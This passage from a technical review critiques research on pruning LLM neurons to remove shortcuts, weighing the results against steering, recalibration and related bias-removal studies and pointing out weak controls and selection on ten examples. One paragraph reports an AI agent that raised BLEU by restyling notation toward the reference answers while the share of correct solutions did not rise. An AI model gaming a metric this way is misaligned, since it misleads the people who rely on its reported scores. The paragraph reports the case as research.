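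Ali and colleagues also varied the share of neurons they removed from Llama 3.1:

| Share of the layer removed | BoolQ | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 75.19 | 88.87 |
| 10% | 80.80 | 89.92 |
| 15% | 81.46 | 90.12 |
| 20% | 81.28 | 91.45 |
| 25% | 80.90 | 92.14 |
| 30% | 81.00 | 92.05 |
| 35% | 82.32 | 92.10 |
| 40% | 79.12 | 90.12 |

On BoolQ, removing the top tenth of the layer produces 5.6 of the 7.1 points gained, as one would expect if a fairly small group of high-scoring neurons were lowering accuracy. On SST-2, removing the top tenth produces only about a third of the gain, and accuracy keeps rising until a quarter of the layer is removed. The best settings remove about 5,000 neurons for BoolQ and 3,600 for SST-2. That is only about 1% of the neurons in the model but a large part of one layer, so the gains need not come from a few identifiable neurons.

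Scoring and pruning through up_proj instead of gate_proj gave 81.84% on BoolQ and 91.02% on SST-2, and down_proj gave 79.53% and 90.36%. Ali and colleagues suggest that gate_proj does best because shortcuts may be concentrated in the gating mechanism. But all three versions delete whole neurons, so the differences more likely come from how each version ranks them. On BoolQ, the gap between gate_proj and up_proj is also smaller than the variation between random draws of the ten examples.

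The prompts leave many ways for accuracy to rise without better reasoning. The NLI prompt, as printed in the paper, asks whether a hypothesis is "true, false, or unclusive", presumably meaning "inconclusive". The Balanced COPA prompt tells the model to choose "the most reasonable question", although the options aren't questions. In SST-5, two of the five labels begin with "very", so a neuron can get a high score by promoting that token, which doesn't determine whether the answer is "very positive" or "very negative". Ali and colleagues don't explain how they count replies that match none of the permitted answers. If pruning only makes such replies less frequent, accuracy can rise without the model understanding the text any better.

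### Steering, fine-tuning and worked examples

For Llama 2, Ali and colleagues compare pruning with three steering methods, which change a model's activations while it runs but not its weights. Inference-time intervention (ITI) shifts the outputs of selected attention heads in a fixed direction. Contrastive activation addition (CAA) adds a fixed vector, the average difference between activations on right and wrong answers. SADI multiplies selected activations by a constant greater than one, so the size of the change depends on the input. It has versions for neurons, attention heads and the running state.

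The figures for steering and fine-tuning exactly match those in *Semantics-Adaptive Activation Intervention for LLMs via Dynamic Steering Vectors* (2024), which introduced SADI, so Ali and colleagues most likely copied them. They left the COPA column blank for every rival method, but the SADI paper reports those results with the same starting accuracy of 70.80%, and the table below includes them.

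| Llama 2 7B | COPA | BoolQ | SST-2 | MMLU | NLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70.80 | 70.52 | 88.63 | 44.90 | 63.11 |
| ITI | 77.20 | 74.10 | 91.38 | 46.07 | 63.97 |
| CAA | 75.20 | 74.98 | 91.16 | 46.17 | 64.13 |
| SADI, running state | 81.00 | 76.25 | 92.15 | 45.66 | 59.28 |
| SADI, neurons | 82.20 | 70.40 | 88.69 | 46.91 | 62.97 |
| SADI, attention heads | 78.80 | 74.35 | 92.20 | 48.23 | 64.21 |
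| Pruning | 74.40 | 78.12 | 93.54 | 49.68 | 63.78 |
| Fine-tuning on the full training set | 93.20 | 88.75 | 96.70 | not available | 90.07 |

Pruning beats steering on MMLU, SST-2 and BoolQ, but trails three of the five steering variants on NLI and all five on COPA. The SST-2 comparison is approximate because the SADI team tested on 1,821 sentences and Ali and colleagues on 872. On the smaller set, Llama 2 starts from 88.87%, which makes the gain 4.67 points instead of 4.91. Pruning also needs far less data. The SADI experiments used between 500 and 2,000 examples to choose components on COPA, SST-2, BoolQ and NLI, although about 150 were enough on COPA.

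Fine-tuning remains far better than pruning when a training set exists. On NLI, fine-tuning gains 27 points, compared with less than one for pruning. If a shortcut was preventing Llama 2 from using good NLI reasoning it already had, removing high-scoring neurons from one layer did almost nothing to fix that.

The comparison leaves out the most natural alternative, which is to put the ten labeled examples in the prompt. The SADI paper reports that five worked examples raised Llama 2's score on SST-5 from 28.24% to 53.21%, a gain of 25 points without changing the model. On Winogrande, a test of commonsense, they added only one point. The examples evidently help on SST-5 largely by showing how the annotators used the five-point scale. Qwen's 10-point gain on SST-5, the largest in the study, may have a similar cause.

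Ali and colleagues also tried the method on XCOPA, a translation of COPA into other languages. Guessing gives 50%.

| Llama 2 7B | Original | Pruned | SADI, neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesian | 51.40 | 55.40 | 63.60 |
| Italian | 61.20 | 67.40 | 68.80 |
| Swahili | 50.20 | 50.80 | 50.20 |
| Tamil | 49.40 | 50.00 | 48.80 |
| Thai | 50.80 | 50.80 | 53.80 |
| Turkish | 49.40 | 51.40 | 50.60 |
| Vietnamese | 51.80 | 54.80 | 60.40 |
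| Chinese | 62.80 | 68.60 | 70.40 |

The paper describes the improvements as consistent across all languages, but Thai did not improve, and Swahili and Tamil barely did. In those languages the model seems to have been guessing both before and after pruning. In Indonesian, amplifying selected neurons raised accuracy by 12 points and pruning raised it by 4, so the model had an ability it wasn't using, and pruning recovered only part of it.

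### Can ten questions pick a good setting?

Accuracy on ten questions is a very coarse measure. On SST-2, a model whose true accuracy is 88.63% will get all ten right with probability:

0.8863¹⁰ ≈ 0.30

At the pruned model's accuracy of 93.54%, the probability of scoring ten out of ten is 0.51, less than twice the probability for a model with no improvement. If the 256 candidates were independent and all had the original accuracy, about 77 would score ten out of ten by chance.

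They aren't independent, since they all answer the same ten questions and many of them give nearly the same answers as the original model. A better calculation starts from what the original model did. In the example that Ali and colleagues describe in detail, Llama 2 got eight of its ten SST-2 examples right. Suppose that some pruned version changes 10% of all answers, half for the better and half for the worse, so that its true accuracy stays the same. To reach ten out of ten it has to correct both errors and keep all eight correct answers:

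(0.05 / 0.1137)² × (1 − 0.05 / 0.8863)⁸ ≈ 0.12

If ten of the 256 candidates behave like this, independently of each other, the chance that at least one gets a perfect score is 73%. A perfect score on the adaptation set is therefore poor evidence that a setting is good. Ties are probably common, and the algorithm has no rule for breaking them.

None of this invalidates the test results. The ten examples come from the training split, so choosing a setting that happens to fit them can't by itself raise accuracy on thousands of other questions. Lucky choices should instead produce many settings that are useless or harmful on the test set, and Ali and colleagues don't report this. In the SST-2 example, pruning layer 10 reduced the error on the ten examples from 20% to zero and the test error from 11.13% to 6.46%, the lowest of any layer. With Llama 3.1 on BoolQ, five random draws of ten examples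 gave an average accuracy of 82.93%, with a standard deviation of 0.65 points. All 23 results in the main comparison are positive, including the one for MMLU, where ten questions cover less than a fifth of the subjects.

Ten questions should not be enough to choose settings this well, so something else must be helping. Good settings may be common. On BoolQ, all seven shares in the table above beat the original model by at least 3.9 points, so the choice of share matters little and the search only has to find a suitable layer. Or the selection may have used more data than the ten examples, as the phrase "held-out validation set" suggests.

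Ali and colleagues may also have used test results to make some design choices. When they varied the number of scoring examples for Llama 2, BoolQ accuracy was 76.72% with five, 78.12% with ten, between 76.2% and 76.4% with 15 to 50, and 78.02% with 100. Ten was also the best number for SST-2, where all the results lie between 92.88% and 93.54%. The main results use ten examples, so a BoolQ gain of about six points is more typical for Llama 2 than the reported 7.6.

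Larger samples made the results almost identical across random draws. With 100 examples, the five BoolQ runs had a standard deviation of 0.02 points, less than the effect of a single question. All five runs very likely removed nearly the same neurons, so the score appears to select a stable set for BoolQ. This consistency supports the score as a measurement, but it doesn't show whether the neurons carry a shortcut or serve the format of the task, since a stable set is equally likely in either case.

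The comparison between correctly and incorrectly answered examples is harder to interpret than it first appears:

| Llama 3.1 8B | Original | Random examples | Answered correctly | Answered incorrectly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 75.19 | 82.35 | 85.25 | 79.81 |
| SST-2 | 88.87 | 92.14 | 92.14 | 87.50 |

If the ten examples are also used to choose the layer, changing them changes that choice as well as the neuron scores. When the model already gets all ten questions right, its accuracy on them is 100% before pruning, so the search can only rule out settings that break something. Oddly, this led to the highest BoolQ accuracy that the paper reports for Llama 3.1. When the model gets all ten wrong, the search favors whichever setting reverses the most answers, which could easily make its other answers worse. On SST-2, the result was worse than not pruning. Scoring neurons on one set and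 choosing the layer on another, in all combinations, would separate the two effects.

### The comparison with random neurons

Ali and colleagues also pruned neurons at random to test whether removing any few thousand neurons from the right layer would raise accuracy, regardless of their scores. They report that random pruning gave virtually no improvement. In the three newer models, accuracy after random pruning matched the original to two decimals in 12 of 18 cases and never differed by more than 0.04 points.

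Those changes are suspiciously close to zero. Removing a random 5% to 40% of a layer should change at least some answers among thousands, even if the gains and losses roughly cancel. Several of the changes are smaller than a single question could produce. On Balanced COPA, one question changes the score by 0.2 points, yet random pruning changed Qwen's accuracy by 0.01. Unless such figures are errors, they must be averages over many runs, most of which left the score unchanged. Most likely, random pruning removed few neurons, or removed them where they hardly matter. It can have an effect, since Llama 2 lost 4.8 points on Balanced COPA and 0.8 on MMLU.

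Ali and colleagues don't mention a search over layers and shares for the random neurons, and the results for those neurons don't look like the best from such a search. For the scored neurons, they used the best of 256 settings. A fair control would remove random neurons at all 256 settings, pick the best setting on the same ten examples, and then report its test accuracy. A second control would remove the same number of random neurons from the layer chosen for the scored neurons. Without these controls, much of the improvement could come from the search rather than the ranking.

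In *Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs*, Li, Pang and colleagues (2026) score each neuron by its effect on the probability of the correct option among the four. This requires labels, and it gives no credit to a neuron that promotes all the options equally. They use five examples per task and shuffle the options of each one three times, so a neuron that just favours option A will tend to score well on one version and badly on the next. They then double the activations of "good" neurons, which support the correct option, and zero those of "bad" neurons, which work against it. They change 100 neurons in total and, for every method including the random control, report the best of 11 mixtures of good and bad neurons.

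In Llama 2 7B, this raised accuracy by an average of 16.7% relative to the original across four language tasks, compared with 0.7% for random neurons. Zeroing bad neurons alone raised it by 10.8%. The gains themselves are somewhat inflated because Li and colleagues chose the best mixture using the same questions they report results on, but the random neurons had the same advantage. A different weakness of the control is that a hundred random neurons are only 0.03% of the model, so nobody would expect them to have much effect. The control therefore provides little evidence about removing 5,000 neurons from one layer.

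Their other results are hard to reconcile with the DSM hypothesis. Silencing only good neurons cut Llama 2's accuracy by 42%, so accuracy can depend heavily on a hundred neurons that support correct answers. Yet Ali and colleagues remove thousands of neurons that support the model's chosen answer, which is usually correct on most of these benchmarks, and accuracy rises. The two findings are compatible if the top-logit score mostly picks out neurons that raise the logits of all the options together, or if the search leaves out the layers that contain the valuable neurons. In either case, the neurons that Ali and colleagues remove are probably not the ones that determine which option the model chooses.

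### Are the removed neurons special?

A successful removal does not show that the particular neurons removed mattered. In *Scalpel and Brush*, Koltcov, Ignatenko and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent remove as many neurons as it could from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model with 250,880 MLP neurons. The agent had to keep the model's written solutions to differential equations about as close to reference answers as before, as measured by symbol overlap (BLEU). In three independent runs, it removed 22%, 15% and 12.5% of the neurons.

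The two smaller sets, of 37,632 and 31,360 neurons, share 86 neurons, while two random sets of those sizes would share about 4,700. The overlap is small because one run removed neurons mostly from the last layers and the other only from the first ones. Yet the pruned models solved second-order equations about equally well. They got 76% and 79% correct on one hidden test set, against 81% for the original model, and 79% and 90% on another, against 84%.

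As is usual in pruning, the agent removed neurons with low importance, judged by their typical activation and the size of what they write. The experiment therefore didn't test whether the neurons with the highest attribution scores are interchangeable. But two almost entirely different sets passed the same test, so passing a test doesn't show that a set is the one responsible for a behavior.

The choice of neurons to remove matters. When Koltcov and colleagues removed a random 5% from every layer, the share of second-order equations that the model solved correctly on their development set fell from 88% to 48%, and removing 20% brought it to zero. In a second experiment, on classifying emotions, they compared a set chosen by the agent with random sets that had the same number of neurons in every layer. Removing the agent's set left performance on the first hidden test unchanged, while removing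 the random sets reduced it to chance. The DSM experiments lack this kind of layer-matched control. Ali and colleagues also don't report how much the neurons removed in different runs overlap, which would be useful to know.

The emotion experiment also shows that selection can go badly even with far more than ten examples. The agent could test its sets on 350 labeled texts and used at most 11 attempts per run. Its largest set, 55% of all neurons, seemed to improve the F1 score (a measure of classification quality) by 0.025, but the changes on the two hidden tests were −0.001 and −0.047. Of the eight final versions for the equation tasks, which the agent had checked on 150 problems, three missed their target on one hidden test and two on the other. All of those had passed the original check by less than one problem. Ali and colleagues chose among many more settings using far fewer examples,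 which makes their unbroken run of gains more surprising.

In the same study, the agent's other task was to raise BLEU by editing a few weights, which it did by changing the model's notation. One edit raised the score on simple polynomial equations from 0.363 to 0.886 on the development set, mainly by putting already correct solutions into the style of the reference answers. On second-order equations, BLEU rose on the hidden tests too, but the share of correct solutions did not. Koltcov and colleagues noticed this because they checked the mathematics separately. Multiple-choice accuracy is a more direct measure than BLEU, but it also depends on the model giving its answer in the expected form.

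### Testing on questions without the suspected cue

Ali and colleagues measured every gain on the test split of the dataset that supplied the ten examples. They describe the result as better "cross-domain performance", meaning the move from the model's original training to the benchmark, and do not report testing a model pruned for one benchmark on another. Li and colleagues found that the same neurons can help on one task and do harm on another, so pruning for one benchmark could well reduce performance on other tasks.

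One of the six benchmarks, COPA, would have allowed a direct test. Kavumba and colleagues (2019), in *When Choosing Plausible Alternatives, Clever Hans can be Clever*, found that common words such as "was" and "went" predict some of its answers. A model trained on only the two alternatives, without the premise, did considerably better than chance. To remove this cue, they wrote a mirrored partner for each training question, with the same alternatives but a different premise. For example, "I bleached the shirt" is correct for the premise "The stain came out of the shirt", and "I patched the shirt" is correct for its partner, "The shirt did not have a hole anymore". Because each alternative is correct once and incorrect once, its words no longer help predict the answer.

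Only the training set contains mirrored questions. The *Balanced COPA* website splits the 500 test questions into 190 "easy" ones, which the model given no premises got right, and 310 "hard" ones, which it got wrong. Most of BERT's advantage over earlier models came from the easy questions.

After pruning, Llama 3.1 answered 32 more questions correctly on this test. If the removed neurons had been responding to telltale words, the gain should come almost entirely from the hard questions, and accuracy on the easy ones should stay level or fall. An improvement in formatting would raise accuracy on both. Ali and colleagues report only the total, but the list of easy and hard questions is public, so the comparison needs only the pruned model's answers. Finding no such pattern would not be decisive, because a 2024 model may rely on different cues from those a small model picked up in 2019.

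## Experiments on answer preferences and copying

Pruning may raise accuracy without improving reasoning if it removes a preference for certain answers. Regardless of the question, a model may be biased toward "positive" over "negative", option A over option D, or an answer that has just appeared in the prompt. This explanation is more mundane than the DSM hypothesis, and it suggests an easier remedy than pruning neurons, namely correcting the model's output probabilities.

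A fixed preference for one answer can lower accuracy by several percentage points. Suppose a model judges film reviews, and the logit of "positive" minus the logit of "negative" follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on +1.5 for positive reviews and −1.5 for negative ones. The model gets 93.3% right. Adding 0.75 to the "positive" logit on every review raises accuracy on positive reviews to 98.8% but lowers it on negative ones to 77.3%, so overall accuracy falls to 88.1%. Removing DSM neurons took Llama 2 from 88.6% to 93.5% on SST-2, so losing a fixed preference of about this size could explain the whole gain.

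Preferences of this size are common. *Beyond Performance* (2024) measures them by dividing the standard deviation of a model's accuracy across the possible answers by its mean accuracy. With two possible answers, a value of 0.6 could mean 80% accuracy on one and 20% on the other. Llama 2 models given at most two worked examples averaged 0.6 or more, and those without instruction tuning averaged around 0.9. On multiple-choice tests, *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (2023) attributes the problem mainly to a preference for particular option letters. Preferences for a position in the list also contribute, but vary more between models and tasks.

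### Neurons that favour a label

Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *UniBias*, looked for neurons and attention heads that push a model towards the same label on every question. They use w_out · u_t to measure how strongly a neuron promotes each label t, and remove the neuron if it meets three conditions:

- It promotes the labels strongly overall.
- It promotes some labels more than others. (The printed formula averages deviations from a mean, which always gives zero, so they presumably used absolute values.)
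- Its activation barely changes between questions, as measured by the standard deviation divided by the mean.

The DSM score has no equivalent of the third condition. A neuron with activations of 2.0, 2.1 and 1.9 on three reviews adds nearly the same amount to "positive" each time, so it can't be responding to much in the review.

Zhou and colleagues used 20 examples per class to set the thresholds, choosing the combination that made the average label logits most equal. They did not use accuracy to make this choice, so lucky selection is less of a concern than in the DSM search. They compared the method with three ways of recalibrating the output. Contextual calibration gives the model a meaningless input such as "N/A", records the probability of each label, and divides the probabilities for the real input by these. If a model gives "positive" 60% on a review but 75% on "N/A", the corrected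 scores are 0.6/0.75 = 0.8 for "positive" and 0.4/0.25 = 1.6 for "negative", so the answer changes to "negative". Domain-context calibration uses random words from the task's own texts instead of "N/A", and prototypical calibration adjusts the boundaries between answers.

The table gives accuracy for Llama 2 7B with one worked example per class, averaged over five choices of examples.

| Test | Original | Contextual | Domain-context | Prototypical | Biased units removed |
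|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 87.22 | 92.24 | 94.15 | 93.90 | 94.54 |
| SST-5 | 46.97 | 51.36 | 51.92 | 55.41 | 53.79 |
| MMLU | 41.73 | 43.72 | 43.57 | 34.12 | 44.83 |
| COPA | 67.60 | 67.80 | 60.40 | 67.80 | 69.00 |
| MNLI | 53.83 | 53.36 | 52.19 | 45.38 | 54.97 |
| Average of 12 tests | 67.07 | 68.49 | 68.70 | 66.81 | 70.46 |

On SST-2, recalibration alone gained 6.9 of the 7.3 points. The DSM experiments used different prompts and an instruction-tuned Llama 2, so recalibration may not explain their result, but a gain of that size on SST-2 doesn't require better reasoning. Recalibration is a less likely explanation for the gains on other tests, because it gained at most 2.0 points on MMLU and 0.2 on COPA, while DSM pruning gained 4.8 and 3.6.

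In this study, removing only the biased attention heads raised the 12-test average to 69.7, compared with 68.4 for removing only the biased neurons. Nearly half of the improvement from removing neurons came from SST-2. One of the biased heads, in layer 16, attended mostly to the last worked example in the prompt, whatever its label. When Zhou and colleagues removed a common set of heads that often met the conditions, the average over six tests rose from 70.8 to 74.0, compared with 74.8 when they chose the units separately for each test. Much of the bias therefore seems to belong to the model rather than to any one dataset.

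### Neurons that favour a wrong answer

Yang, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Biases for Instruction-following Language Models via Bias Neurons Elimination*, used labels to look for harmful neurons directly. For each question they took the wrong answer to which the model gave the highest probability. A neuron's score is:

B = A(wrong answer) − max(A(right answer), 0)

Here A is the neuron's activation times the gradient of the answer's probability. A neuron that supports both answers equally scores zero. Yang and colleagues averaged over ten paraphrases of the instruction and used 20 labeled questions. They removed between 3 and 170 units from the attention layers and MLPs of Flan-T5 models. They chose how many to remove based on accuracy on a separate labeled set, which had up to 500 questions for the larger datasets.

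The next table shows the results for Flan-T5-base, which has 250 million parameters. The BBQ tests concern stereotypes, MRPC involves judging whether two sentences are equivalent, and RTE and QNLI are inference tests.

| Test | Original | Contextual | Domain-context | Units removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ, social class | 65.63 | 43.95 | 47.78 | 71.68 |
| BBQ, age | 43.60 | 39.13 | 40.01 | 60.32 |
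| BBQ, disability | 43.44 | 39.65 | 40.46 | 62.88 |
| MRPC | 60.95 | 65.83 | 75.01 | 73.27 |
| RTE | 68.16 | 76.82 | 75.05 | 76.46 |
| QNLI | 80.51 | 67.88 | 68.74 | 84.44 |

Removing the same number of random units changed accuracy by no more than 0.2 points on the two tests where Yang and colleagues tried it, so the choice of units clearly matters. On MRPC and RTE, however, the better of the two recalibration methods slightly outperforms removal, so correcting the answer preference is enough to explain the gains from removal on those tests.

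Recalibration did badly on BBQ, but this may be due to the way contextual calibration estimates bias. It uses the model's response to a content-free input such as "N/A", for which "can't answer" is a sensible response. It would therefore treat the model's support for "can't answer" as a bias and penalise it, even on BBQ's many ambiguous questions, where that answer is correct. So the poor result doesn't prove that the removed units did something more sophisticated than shift a preference.

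The BBQ gains could come from the model answering "can't answer" more often. Suppressing units found on the social-class questions also improved results on age and disability, and such a shift would also have this effect. Yang and colleagues give one example in which the model stops naming the cashier and correctly says it can't answer, but also one in which it switches from one named person to the correct one. Separate accuracies for questions with and without enough information would show how much each kind of change contributed, but they report only the total.

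In one of their two MRPC examples, removal flips the answer from "not equivalent" to "equivalent", and in the other it does the reverse. A single fixed preference can't explain both flips, but the two examples use different instructions, and the model may favour a different answer under each wording. The standard deviation of MRPC accuracy across the ten paraphrases fell from 4.17 to 0.65 points, which is consistent with this explanation.

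### Option letters and shuffled questions

Choi, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Selection Bias with Node Pruning and Auxiliary Options*, measured the distribution of answers before and after removal. They shuffled the options of each question and subtracted the model's average internal state when it was right from its average state when it was wrong. Averaging over 32 questions gave a "bias vector", b. They then removed entries of the final running state, which are not MLP neurons, by zeroing rows of the matrix W that turns this state into logits. They ranked each entry i by:

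sum over all tokens j of b_i × W_ij

This sum covers the whole vocabulary, so it measures how far an entry moves all the logits together, which has no effect on the softmax output. The formula is an odd way to look for a preference between letters, because it doesn't measure how far the entry moves A relative to B.

The method nevertheless helped two of three models on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. Imbalance in the table is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distribution of correct letters and the distribution of the model's answers, so zero means they match. The last column shows the results when Choi and colleagues left the weights unchanged, added "I don't know" as an option, and took the model's highest-ranked answer among the other options.

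| Model | Accuracy, before → after removal | Imbalance, before → after removal | Accuracy with extra option only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 52.3 → 56.7 | 0.494 → 0.302 | 60.7 |
| Bloomz 7B | 43.9 → 46.8 | 0.283 → 0.191 | 48.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 67.4 → 67.2 | 0.040 → 0.040 | 69.8 |

Accuracy rose where the answers became more balanced. Mistral had little imbalance to remove here. On MMLU-Redux, a cleaned-up part of MMLU, its imbalance was 0.186 and removal still had no effect, so the method doesn't always find the source of a preference. In all three models the extra option worked better than removal, which again suggests that much of the lost accuracy is easy to recover.

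Part of the measured preference may come from the scoring. Choi and colleagues add the logit of "A" to the logit of "A" with a space before it, and do the same for the other letters. If the two logits are 10 and 2 for A and 7 and 6 for B, B wins by 13 to 12, although the model would almost always output A. Adding each letter's two probabilities instead would avoid this.

Li and colleagues used shuffled questions to find "good" and "bad" neurons, which controls for letter preferences. For each example, they listed the 5,000 highest-scoring and 5,000 lowest-scoring neurons. They discarded as ambiguous any neuron that was in the high list for one example and the low list for another. They then summed each remaining neuron's scores and kept the 100 neurons with the highest totals as good and the 100 with the lowest as bad.

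Li and colleagues' target, the probability of the correct option among the four, favors the correct letter over the wrong ones, as intended. On 300 questions about names, a rival method that scored the correct letter against the whole vocabulary raised that letter's probability 245 times, but in 151 of those cases it also raised the probability of at least one wrong letter. With their combined set of good and bad neurons, this happened in 40 of 244 cases.

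The results for bad neurons alone are the most relevant to pruning. The next table shows the relative change after silencing 100 bad neurons and changing nothing else. Each cell gives the change in accuracy over all shuffled versions, followed by the change in the number of questions the model "understands", meaning it gets at least two of the three versions right.

| Task | Llama 2 7B | Baichuan 2 7B | Llama 2 13B |
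|---|---|---|---|
| Naming entity types | +10.0% / +26.0% | +19.1% / +15.3% | +2.7% / +2.7% |
| Splitting sentences into phrases | worse | +15.7% / +8.8% | +3.8% / +4.4% |
| Sentiment | +24.3% / +46.0% | +32.3% / +19.0% | +0.6% / 0.0% |
| Commonsense | +8.9% / +22.0% | +10.0% / +10.4% | +7.6% / +6.1% |

These figures are more trustworthy than the combined results, because Li and colleagues fixed the setting for silencing bad neurons alone in advance, while the combined results come from the best of 11 mixtures on the test questions. However, each test set contains 50 questions originally classed as understood by Llama 2 7B and 50 classed as not understood, so the 46% rise on sentiment amounts to 23 more questions out of 100. The gain could be quite different on a natural mix of questions.

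Shuffling rules out the explanation that the edited model has acquired a new preference for a letter that happens to be right more often, but not that it has lost an old preference. If a model already favours A, a neuron that promotes A further will tend to hurt more on the versions where A is wrong than it helps where A is right. It can therefore end up among the bad neurons, and silencing it would make the model's answers more consistent across versions. The filter for ambiguous neurons would catch only some of these cases.

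Shuffling the answer letters also does not remove preferences for particular words. In the sentiment task, the four options are always "positive", "negative", "neutral" and "not sure", and "not sure" is never correct, so a neuron that promotes it will always count as bad. Silencing such neurons might explain part of the large sentiment gains, and counting "not sure" answers before and after silencing would show whether it does.

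Li and colleagues also tested whether the neurons they found for one task help on another. On Llama 2 7B, they used larger sets of neurons and excluded those shared between tasks. Enhancing sentiment with 720 good and 480 bad neurons raised sentiment accuracy by 10.7% but lowered commonsense accuracy by 11.8%. Enhancing commonsense with 100 good and 400 bad neurons raised commonsense accuracy by 10.7% but lowered sentiment accuracy by 18.3%. A neuron's value evidently depends on the task, although doubling the good neurons may have caused some of the damage. These results fit an answer preference, which helps only when it suits the mix of correct answers, but the two tasks could also conflict for deeper reasons.

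### Copying answers from the prompt

When a prompt contains worked examples, a model sometimes repeats one of their answers instead of working out its own. In *Mitigating Copy Bias in In-Context Learning through Neuron Pruning*, Ali, Wolf and Titov (2026) searched for neurons that cause this copying. Their method is similar to that of the DSM study, which Ali also led, but here the researchers specified the suspected shortcut in advance and tested the result on other tasks.

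The copying experiment used 400 prompts, each with two examples that pair a word with its number of vowels, such as "Dolphin → 2, Beautiful → 5, Octopus →". The correct answer here is 3, and answering 2 or 5 is a copying error. The correct answer never matched the answer in either example. The experiment used 300 prompts to score neurons and the other 100 to choose what to remove.

Across nine models, 38% to 78% of the errors on two-example prompts were copying errors. If wrong answers were spread evenly over the other counts from one to eight, about 29% (two out of seven) would match an example by chance, so the models seem to copy.

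The target for the score is |P(copied answer) − P(correct answer)|, added up over the answers in the prompt. Ali, Wolf and Titov apply integrated gradients to each neuron's weights in 20 steps and then normalise:

R_j = average over prompts k of (IG_jk − min_j) / (max_j − min_j)

In the formula as printed, min_j and max_j are neuron j's own lowest and highest scores, so the result ignores the size and sign of its effect. For example, a neuron with scores of −3, −1, −1 and −1 narrows the gap on every prompt but gets 0.75, while a neuron with scores of 1, 1, 1 and 5 widens it on every prompt but gets 0.25. The paper's code may do something more sensible, such as comparing neurons within each prompt.

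They tried removing 1% to 10% of each layer and kept the setting that did best on the 100 validation prompts, which for GPT-2 Small was 5% of the first layer. They then tested the same pruned model on 18 other tasks, such as putting verbs into the past tense and naming capitals. Across eight models and one to four examples per prompt, accuracy usually rose and never fell by more than four points. For GPT-2 Small, past-tense accuracy with two examples rose from 25% to 38%.

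Unlike the DSM results, these gains come from tasks that played no part in selecting the neurons. The comparison with other selection methods is also fairly convincing. In an ablation on antonyms and capital letters with three small models, the average gain was 8.0 points with the full score, 4.5 without normalisation, and 0.2 with the same percentage of random neurons. When Ali, Wolf and Titov scored neurons by the model's highest probability instead of the gap, the gain was only 2.6 points, nearly all of it from GPT-2 Small on antonyms. The DSM score also uses the model's top answer, so it may be poorly suited to finding this shortcut.

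The effect that transfers between tasks may still be a simple preference for avoiding answers that appear in the examples. Copying is always wrong in the vowel prompts, so both the scoring and the validation reward a model that merely avoids those answers. Such a model should gain most on tasks where answers seldom repeat. Averaged over the eight models and all numbers of examples, the gain was 12.0 points for converting letters to lower case and 8.8 for the past tense, but only 1.8 for naming a person's religion and 0.9 for naming a continent, where the correct answer often appears in the examples. This pattern isn't conclusive, because the gain for naming a country's capital was just 2.3 points even though capitals don't repeat. Small models may not have learned the facts that such tasks require.

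SST-2 has only two labels, so a prompt that includes both always contains the correct answer. On this dataset, pruning the neurons raised Llama 2 7B's accuracy from 87.3% to 89.8% with two examples. Balancing the labels in the examples achieved 88.1% without pruning. With four examples, pruning added only 0.2 points.

A test with "task vectors" offers better evidence that the pruned models infer the task more accurately. A task vector is an internal state that the model computes from the worked examples. When researchers insert it into a run without examples, the model often still performs the task. Task vectors from pruned versions of OPT 2.7B and Bloom 560M gave higher accuracy on plurals and capitals than those from the original models. Avoiding earlier answers wouldn't explain this improvement, because these runs contain no earlier answers to copy or avoid.

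In a stronger model, the gains are smaller and a plain instruction achieves much of the same effect. The instruction describes the task, such as converting verbs to the gerund. The following figures show accuracy with two examples, averaged over four grammar tasks.

| Model | Original | Instruction added | Neurons removed | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| Bloom 560M | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
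| Llama 3 8B | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.90 |

Pruning left most other abilities intact. On retrieval tests that require a model to find and repeat information from a long text, Llama 3.1 scored 98.4% before pruning and 98.2% after, so the removed neurons aren't needed for copying on request. MMLU scores for Llama 2 and Llama 3 barely changed. The main harm was to Llama 3 8B's ordinary text prediction. Its perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts the next token) rose by 12%, compared with less than 2% for most of the other models.

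### Checks that would separate the explanations

Three checks would help to distinguish the loss of an answer preference from better reasoning. The simplest is to compare how often the model gives each answer before and after neurons are removed, along with its accuracy on the questions where each answer is correct. If "positive" falls from 60% of answers to 50% on a balanced test, and accuracy rises on negative reviews but falls on positive ones, a shifted preference is the likely cause. Shuffling the options tests for preferences for particular letters or positions, but not for the words in the options. Recalibration tests whether the same gain is possible without removing any neurons.

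| Study | Answers before and after | Shuffled options | Recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSM pruning | not reported | not reported | not reported |
| Zhou and colleagues | balance of label logits used to choose units | only in analysing one attention head | three methods |
| Yang and colleagues | not reported | not reported | two methods |
| Choi and colleagues | reported | used to find the bias vector | not among the main comparisons |
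| Li and colleagues | not reported | three versions of each question | not reported |
| Ali, Wolf and Titov | share of copying errors | not applicable to most tasks | not reported |

The equivalent of recalibration for copying would be to subtract a constant from the logit of every answer that appears in the prompt. Ali, Wolf and Titov compared their method with reweighted examples and automatically written instructions, but not with this subtraction. With their method, copying errors fell from 24% to 15% of all errors on an object-counting task with Llama 3 8B and four examples.

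It would be better to recalibrate the pruned model as well as the original, because pruning might remove a preference and improve reasoning at the same time. If the pruned model is still ahead, a fixed preference can't be the whole explanation. On a test with two answers, researchers could instead calculate the AUC, here the chance that a random positive review gets a higher "positive" score than a random negative one. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change the AUC. For DSM pruning on SST-2, this calculation would need only the two logits for each of the 872 test sentences, before and after pruning.

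## Experiments with planted shortcuts

On an ordinary benchmark, nobody knows for certain which accidental patterns a model exploits, so a rise in accuracy after pruning has several possible explanations. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting a pattern in the training data. They can then measure how much the model relies on the pattern by comparing test inputs that differ only in whether they contain it, and check whether a detection method finds the units that respond to it. Some experiments also force a model to store new information in particular weights, so that researchers know the correct location too.

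### Actor names in film reviews

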